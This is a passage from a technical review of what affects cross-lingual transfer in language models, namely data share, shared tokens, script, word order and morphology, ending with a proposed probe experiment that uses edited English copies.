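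The order of the training data can matter even when each language's overall share is fixed. Schäfer and colleagues trained one model on a 90/10 mixture of the two clones for the first half and a 10/90 mixture for the second, so each clone still made up half the text. With 2.4 billion tokens, this model had perplexities of 22.8 and 20.4, compared with 23.3 for both clones when the mixture stayed at 50/50. When training switched completely from one clone to the other halfway through, the model forgot the first almost entirely.

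### From clones to French

The effect mostly disappeared when Schäfer and colleagues replaced the clones with English and French. At 10% of the text, French had a token efficiency of 1.05 with separate vocabularies and 1.27 when identical word pieces shared a token. With shared tokens, one English token was worth only about 0.03 French ones. The efficiency fell below 1 with longer training and nearly doubled with a larger model. Switching between 90/10 and 10/90 halfway through training, which had helped the clones, made both languages worse.

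The activations did not become clearly more similar either. The table gives cosine similarities for models with separate vocabularies.

| Layer | Clones, 50/50 | Clones, 90/10 | English–French, 50/50 | English–French, 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

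The English–French values are not directly comparable with those for clones, because translations do not correspond exactly token by token and the researchers matched tokens by similarity instead. The change from 50/50 to 90/10 is still informative, and for French it is close to zero. Schäfer and colleagues call the evidence for real languages inconclusive and suggest that small models rely on surface features, which clones share but real languages do not.

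Clones may also be a special case because passages are assigned to them at random. The clone a passage appears in is therefore unrelated to its content, whereas French books cover different subjects from English ones. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), which trained small models from scratch, suggests why this difference could matter. The identity of the language took up more of the representation in its imbalanced models than in its balanced ones. Knowing the language was also informative in the imbalanced models, so training can favor keeping languages apart.

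### Controlled mixtures of real languages

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 178 million parameters for *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, varying the share of English in the training data from 20% to 90%. German, French, Arabic and Chinese each made up an equal share of the rest, from 20% down to 2.5%. All mixtures used the same tokenizer, which was trained on equal amounts of text in the five languages.

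They broke the activations down into features, which are components that respond to particular kinds of text, and measured how evenly each feature responded across languages:

H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ

Here pₗ is the proportion of the feature's active passages that are in language l. H is zero for a feature that responds to only one language and highest for one that responds equally to all five. In every mixture, the middle layers had the most evenly shared features, and a model trained without any English showed the same pattern. The overlap between other languages' features and English features rose from 77% to 84% as English's share of the training data grew. This agrees with the cloned-language results, since the overlap rose while every other language's share shrank.

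English probes may still not transfer better in those models, because a feature can respond in two languages but more weakly in one, which could move a probe's score across its threshold. In a separate analysis, Harrasse and colleagues linked poor performance outside English partly to weak features in the late layers. They also found that the tokenizer split Arabic words into many pieces despite its balanced training, and that the first layers had to reassemble them.

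A study of task performance keeps the amount of text in each language fixed while its share falls. Sedova, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions*, cut German, French, Chinese and Hindi to about 350 million tokens each. They trained one model on the scarce text alone and another on a mixture with 97.5% English. On the five tasks available in all four languages, where guessing would score about 35%, the average accuracies were:

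| Language | Scarce text alone (100% share) | With English added (2.5% share) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 38.0 | 42.7 |
| French | 38.4 | 43.7 |
| Chinese | 38.2 | 42.3 |
| Hindi | 37.9 | 38.4 |

Reducing the share from 100% to 2.5% helped in three of the four languages and did no harm in the other. The gain did not closely follow linguistic distance, because Chinese gained almost as much as German, while Hindi, a distant relative of English, gained almost nothing. The quality of the Hindi questions, which are translations, may partly explain this. These results measure what the models can do in each language, so they are better evidence about encoding than about transfer loss.

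### The missing probe experiment

No published study appears to have trained a probe on English in models with controlled language proportions and then applied it to the other languages. *Steering into New Embedding Spaces* (2025) lists the lack of such models as a limitation of its work on cross-lingual alignment and suggests training models from scratch with different proportions of each language.

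Existing collections of bilingual models would be a start, though most were built to answer other questions. *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) trained sixteen models that pair English with Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek, and published all their checkpoints. The second language makes up a quarter of the text in some models and half in others, but the order of training also changes. *Beetle* (2026) has 285 bilingual models covering 21 first languages, but it keeps the overall mixture fixed and varies only the timing. In *Double Trouble* (2026), models are trained on the same amount of English with or without a second language. This separates share from amount only for English, not for the language to which a probe would transfer.

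Three models would be enough for a first test with French:

| Model | French tokens | English tokens | French share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 billion | 1 billion | 9% |
| B | 0.1 billion | 10 billion | 1% |
| C | 1 billion | 10 billion | 9% |

A and B have the same amount of French, but it makes up a smaller share of B's data. A and C have the same share of French, but C has more of it. If scarcity depends on the absolute amount, transfer loss should be similar in A and B and smaller in C. If it depends on the share, the loss should be similar in A and C and larger in B. The cloned languages suggest another possibility, that the loss is smaller in B than in A because English dominates more. Repeating the test with Japanese would show whether the answer depends on linguistic distance. Measuring transfer loss would also require training a probe on the test language in each model.

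## Experiments that change script, word order or morphology and keep the data fixed

Japanese differs from English in script, word order and morphology all at once, so even a controlled comparison with French could not show which difference matters. Researchers can separate the three by changing one property of every sentence in an English corpus while keeping the amount of text the same. They then pretrain a small model on the edited text together with either the original or a real language such as Spanish.

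### English in new symbols

K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, made "Fake-English" by adding a large constant to the Unicode number of every character in English Wikipedia text. Fake-English keeps English grammar, meanings and word frequencies but shares no word pieces with any other language. The team pretrained BERT models, which learn to predict hidden words from the text on both sides, on pairs of languages with up to a gigabyte of text per language.

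They then fine-tuned the models on XNLI, a multilingual test of natural language inference where guessing scores 33%. Replacing English with Fake-English lowered accuracy in Spanish from 72.3% to 70.9%, in Russian from 66.4% to 65.7% and in Hindi from 60.1% to 59.6%. A model fine-tuned on Fake-English scored 78.0% in Fake-English and 77.5% in ordinary English.

For a second task, finding the names of people and places, they used BERT's activations as features for a separate network, which is closer to probing. The score rose slightly in Spanish and Hindi and fell from 57.1 to 54.2 in Russian.

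These results surprised researchers who had credited transfer to shared word pieces. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) had found that a BERT trained only on English could find names in another language only as far as the two languages shared word pieces, and hardly at all across scripts. Pretraining on both languages seems to remove most of that dependence. However, Philippy and colleagues note that Hindi had little overlap with English to remove, and that the other pairs have similar word order, which may make overlap less important.

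Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021), in *When is BERT Multilingual?*, extended the method to English, French, Hindi and Arabic, with about 100 million tokens of each. They paired each language with an edited copy of itself and also fine-tuned each model on the copy to get the within-language score needed to calculate transfer loss. When only the symbols changed, the transfer loss was 1.0 point in inference, 1.9 in finding names and 0.4 in part-of-speech tagging.

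The losses were larger when the two halves of the corpus came from different sources. The loss in finding names rose to 4.9 points when the copy used different Wikipedia text, and to 22.0 when it used general web text. The grammar and the amount of text were the same in all three versions. A real language whose text covers different subjects from the English text could therefore show a loss that neither scarcity nor linguistic distance explains.

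### Shared tokens in autoregressive models

Vocabulary overlap mattered much more in a recent experiment with models closer to current ones. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained 24 autoregressive models, each on English and one other language. Each model has 85 million non-embedding parameters and processed 6.6 billion tokens.

All the models split text the same way, but the researchers varied which tokens the two languages shared. They ranked the shared tokens by how similarly XLM-R represents them in both languages. For example, "actor" means the same in English and Spanish, while "pie" means "foot" in Spanish. Some models shared only the more similar half of these tokens, and others only the less similar half. The table gives XNLI accuracy in the second language after fine-tuning on English.

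| Second language | All overlapping tokens shared | Similar half | Dissimilar half | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 |

Without shared tokens, transfer accuracy was close to chance in most languages, although English accuracy stayed between 75% and 79% in every version. Sharing only the similar half of the tokens worked better than sharing only the dissimilar half in every language except Spanish, and the gap was widest in Arabic, at 12 points. Each half made up 8% to 10% of the text there, so frequency cannot explain most of that gap. In Turkish, sharing only the similar half worked almost 7 points better than sharing all the tokens, so false friends may do some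 harm there, contrary to the paper's title.

Removing shared tokens lowered performance by 1.4 points in Spanish in BERT but by 32 points here. Other links between the languages in BERT may explain part of the difference. BERT adds a learned vector for each position in the sentence, and both languages use the same vectors. During training it also replaces some hidden words with random ones, which can come from the other language.

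Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, tested these links in a tiny BERT trained on 228,000 words of the New Testament and a re-encoded copy. Without fine-tuning the model, they measured how often the activations for a word or sentence were closest to those for its counterpart in the other version. The score fell from 0.70 to 0.30 when each language had its own position vectors. It fell to 0.12 when they also removed the random replacements and gave each language its own special tokens, such as the marker for a hidden word.

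The models of Kallini and colleagues use rotary position embeddings, which represent the distance between tokens inside the attention mechanism and are now common in large language models. They have no learned position vectors or random replacements. This explanation is tentative because it relies on comparing studies that differ in many other ways. The roughly equal amounts of text could also have contributed, since Schäfer and colleagues found that cloned languages transferred poorly in balanced mixtures and much better when one clone dominated.

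Languages with different scripts can still share tokens. In the Arabic text, 61% of the tokens also occurred in the English text. The models without shared tokens therefore test a more extreme separation than exists between English and Arabic.

### Reversed, shuffled and reordered sentences

Dufter and Schütze also reversed every sentence in the re-encoded copy. Their score fell from 0.70 to 0.01, although the model predicted hidden words about as well as before. They suggest that BERT could not match the position vectors, because the first word of an English sentence corresponds to the last word of its reversed copy, whose position depends on sentence length. If so, models that represent relative positions might cope better. In a larger model trained on English, German and Hindi, reversing the German text lowered German XNLI accuracy from 57% to 41% and left Hindi accuracy almost unchanged.

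K and colleagues got similar results when they randomly shuffled words in both languages during pretraining. With the most shuffling, XNLI accuracy fell from 70.9% to 62.5% in Spanish, from 65.7% to 53.6% in Russian and from 59.6% to 43.1% in Hindi. In Hindi, the score for finding names fell from 62.9 to 2.9. But they fine-tuned and tested these models on sentences in normal order, which the models had rarely seen in pretraining, so some of the drop may come from weaker encoding in both languages rather than from poorer transfer.

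Deshpande and colleagues avoid much of this problem by measuring transfer loss. They also tried a more realistic change, rearranging English sentences into French order and French, Hindi and Arabic sentences into English order. Their losses in points, averaged over the four languages, were:

| Change to the copy | Inference | Finding names | Tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| New symbols, same order | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
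| Order of another language | 0.9 | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Random order | 3.6 | 26.3 | 11.2 |
| Reversed order | 10.2 | 49.1 | 30.2 |

Realistic reordering did much less harm than reversing or shuffling. Philippy and colleagues warn that reversed and shuffled sentences may exaggerate the importance of syntax, because such changes are unlikely in natural languages. The losses don't simply follow typological distance. On a name-finding task, putting French sentences in English order lowered the score by 21.9 points, while doing the same to Hindi lowered it by only 8.4.

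The labels may inflate the drop in scores for finding names. This dataset marks the first word of a name differently from the rest, and the labels move with their words. In a reversed sentence, "New York" becomes "York New", with the label for the start of a name on its last word. A model trained on ordinary English has learned to put that label on the first word. That would help explain why reversing English lowered scores by 44.5 points in finding names but only 0.7 in tagging.

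### Grouping words and ordering phrases

Languages arrange phrases in different orders but usually keep the words of a phrase together. Chai, Liang and Duan (2022), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual Masked Language Models*, tested these two properties separately. In one version of English, they shuffled the parts of each phrase but kept the phrases intact. In another, they scattered the words of each sentence. Each change reversed the order of about half of all word pairs.

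Models pretrained with Russian and fine-tuned on English reached an XNLI accuracy in Russian of 73.9% when the English was normal, 71.3% when its phrases were shuffled and 35.1% when its words were scattered. Their accuracy in the same three versions of English was 83.9%, 81.4% and 71.3%. Transfer therefore seems to depend more on which words are grouped together than on the order of the phrases. Several of the features used to calculate syntactic distance, such as whether the object follows the verb, describe phrase order, so the measure may give weight to differences that do little harm to transfer.

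Chai and colleagues also changed one word-order rule at a time, for example by moving verbs after their objects or turning prepositions into postpositions. These edits changed XNLI accuracy by less than a point in nearly every case, and they concluded that phrase order contributes little. But the edits reversed only 3% to 4% of word pairs, because they applied only to phrases of a simple form.

The results of a second test are more consistent than that conclusion suggests. Chai and colleagues averaged each sentence's activations at the eighth layer, without fine-tuning, and checked how often an English sentence's nearest neighbour was its translation. The changes in accuracy, calculated from the published scores, are:

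| Language | Its own order | Normal English (%) | Verb after object | Postpositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Verb after object, postpositions | 60.6 | +6.3 | +4.4 |
| Turkish | Verb after object, postpositions | 58.9 | +5.6 | +1.5 |
| Russian | Verb before object, prepositions | 78.1 | −4.5 | −8.0 |
| Spanish | Verb before object, prepositions | 82.2 | −4.1 | −1.8 |
| Thai | Verb before object, prepositions | 59.9 | −5.3 | −8.1 |
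| Vietnamese | Verb before object, prepositions | 76.0 | −7.3 | −3.3 |

All twelve changes are in the direction the distance hypothesis predicts. English became easier to match with Hindi and Turkish when rearranged into their word order, and harder to match with the other four languages. General damage from parsing errors could not have produced the gains. The evidence is weaker than twelve independent results would be, because both edits use the same baseline for each language and, according to the paper, this test is unstable. Moving adjectives after nouns gave mixed results, but that edit reversed only 0.5% of word pairs.

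### Script and word order together

Real languages often differ in both script and word order, and together these differences can reduce transfer far more than their separate effects suggest. Deshpande and colleagues tested this with English and an edited copy of it. Each cell gives the transfer loss in points for inference, finding names and tagging, in that order.

| Order of the copy | Same symbols | New symbols |
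|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | – | 2.1 / 2.3 / 0.5 |
| French order | 1.8 / 7.8 / 0.9 | 5.7 / 14.2 / 2.0 |
| Random | 5.0 / 28.5 / 11.9 | 27.7 / 46.3 / 59.0 |
| Reversed | 3.4 / 44.5 / 0.7 | 19.2 / 51.5 / 42.7 |

Together, new symbols and reversed word order lower tagging scores by 42.7 points, although their separate effects add up to only 1.2. The interaction is much smaller with French word order, where inference scores fall by 5.7 points and the separate effects add up to 3.9.

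Any tokens the copy shares with the original can help the model match the rest. With entirely new symbols, the model has to use context to work out which tokens correspond, and a different word order makes those contexts less alike. Measurements of token embeddings support this explanation. With new symbols and unchanged order, 90% of English tokens were closest to their own counterpart in the copy. The figure fell to 57% with French order and 0.2% with reversed order. Across six versions of the re-encoded text, those with better matching tended to lose less performance on inference (rank correlation 0.94).

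This interaction would distort a regression with separate terms for script and syntactic distance. Differences in word order could appear to do almost no harm in a study of languages written in the Latin alphabet, but much more in a study of languages in other scripts.

### Morphology or too little text?

Morphology is harder to isolate than script because adding or removing word endings also changes how many words a sentence has and how a tokenizer splits them. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen instead compared natural languages and tried to account for the amount of text. They began with 1,989 monolingual models in 252 languages. Among models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, those for agglutinative languages still predicted text less well than those for fusional languages.

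One possible explanation is that tokenizers split words in the wrong places, such as "books" into "boo" and "ks" instead of "book" and "s". Arnett and Bergen tested this in 22 languages. Tokenizers found the right boundary in 66% of the test words in agglutinative languages and 53% in fusional ones, so on this explanation agglutinative languages should have had the advantage.

Less efficient tokenization did not explain much either. Agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens for the same text, but the number of tokens was unrelated to how well the models predicted text. How evenly a tokenizer used its vocabulary explained about 3% of the variation in performance, while morphological type explained 10%.

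The remaining explanation is that equal-looking amounts of text contain unequal amounts of content. The byte premium measures this by comparing texts with the same content:

byte premium(L) = bytes in L / bytes in English

A language with a byte premium of 3 needs three times as many bytes as English to express the same content. A 100-megabyte corpus in that language therefore holds as much content as about 33 megabytes of English, and matching 100 megabytes of English takes 300. Data share needs the same correction. If the language makes up 0.3% of a model's training bytes, its content corresponds to only 0.1% measured in English bytes, so the uncorrected share is off by log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 halvings.

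Arnett and Bergen then compared the Goldfish models, whose developers had corrected the training sets for byte premiums. Average perplexity was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones. The difference was no longer significant, which is their main evidence that data rather than morphology causes the gap.

The test is too imprecise to rule out a gap. The published t statistic (1.180) also doesn't match the p-value (0.077), which would require a t of about 1.78. If the p-value is correct, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 23 perplexity points, so the true gap could be zero or twice the observed 11 points.

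Byte premiums depend partly on script but also on word length, which is a result of morphology. The correction therefore gives languages with long words more text. If that closes the gap, it shows that extra text can compensate for the difficulty, but the language's structure may still have contributed to the gap. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* treats morphology as an interaction for similar reasons. It reports that the gap shrinks substantially after adjusting for sequence length and the number of vocabulary entries each language gets.

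All of this evidence concerns how well a model learns a language, so it applies to within-language accuracy. Monolingual models cannot show whether an English probe would transfer better to Turkish if Turkish had fewer suffixes.

### Applying the results to a linear probe

None of these experiments fits a linear probe. The fine-tuned results may understate how much word order matters to a probe, because fine-tuning can make the activations depend less on word order. When Chai and colleagues shuffled the phrases of English, Russian scores fell by 2.7 points on natural language inference after fine-tuning, but by 28.7 points on matching sentences by their raw activations.

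Matching sentences also differs from probing because it compares every number in the activations, so a difference in some unrelated property can make the wrong sentence the nearest one. A probe uses a single direction, which may still be similar in both languages, so its score could fall by much less than 28.7 points. Like a probe, the network that K and colleagues trained to find names used fixed activations, but it could combine information from the whole sentence, which a linear probe at one token cannot.

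Word order also affects probes in current models in a way that experiments with BERT cannot detect. An autoregressive model's activation at a verb reflects only the words up to that point. In "the keys are here", the model has already processed the subject when it reaches "are". If the verb comes first, the model hasn't processed the subject yet, so no probe at the verb can detect whether the two agree. BERT doesn't have this limitation because its activation at the verb also reflects the words after it. Using the activation at the end of the sentence avoids the problem, provided the model still encodes the agreement there.

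Results about shared tokens are probably more relevant when they come from autoregressive models, but the models Kallini and colleagues used were small and covered only two languages each. A large multilingual model may also link two languages through a third. For example, Tajik shares its alphabet with Russian, and Russian text contains English names and loanwords. These links could make up for some of the missing overlap between Tajik and English.

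A direct test would be to pretrain an autoregressive model on English and an edited copy of it, train a grammaticality probe on each, and apply the English probe to the copy. Every sentence would keep its label, so translation errors could not affect the result. One copy could use new symbols, another could put verbs after their objects, and a third could do both. To test morphology, another copy could attach prepositions and possessives to nouns as suffixes, so that "from our houses" becomes "housesourfrom", much like the Turkish *evlerimizden*. Repeating each version with the copy making up 50%, 10% and 1% of the text, while keeping the total amount of text fixed, would show whether the English probe loses more accuracy on the copy as the copy becomes scarcer.
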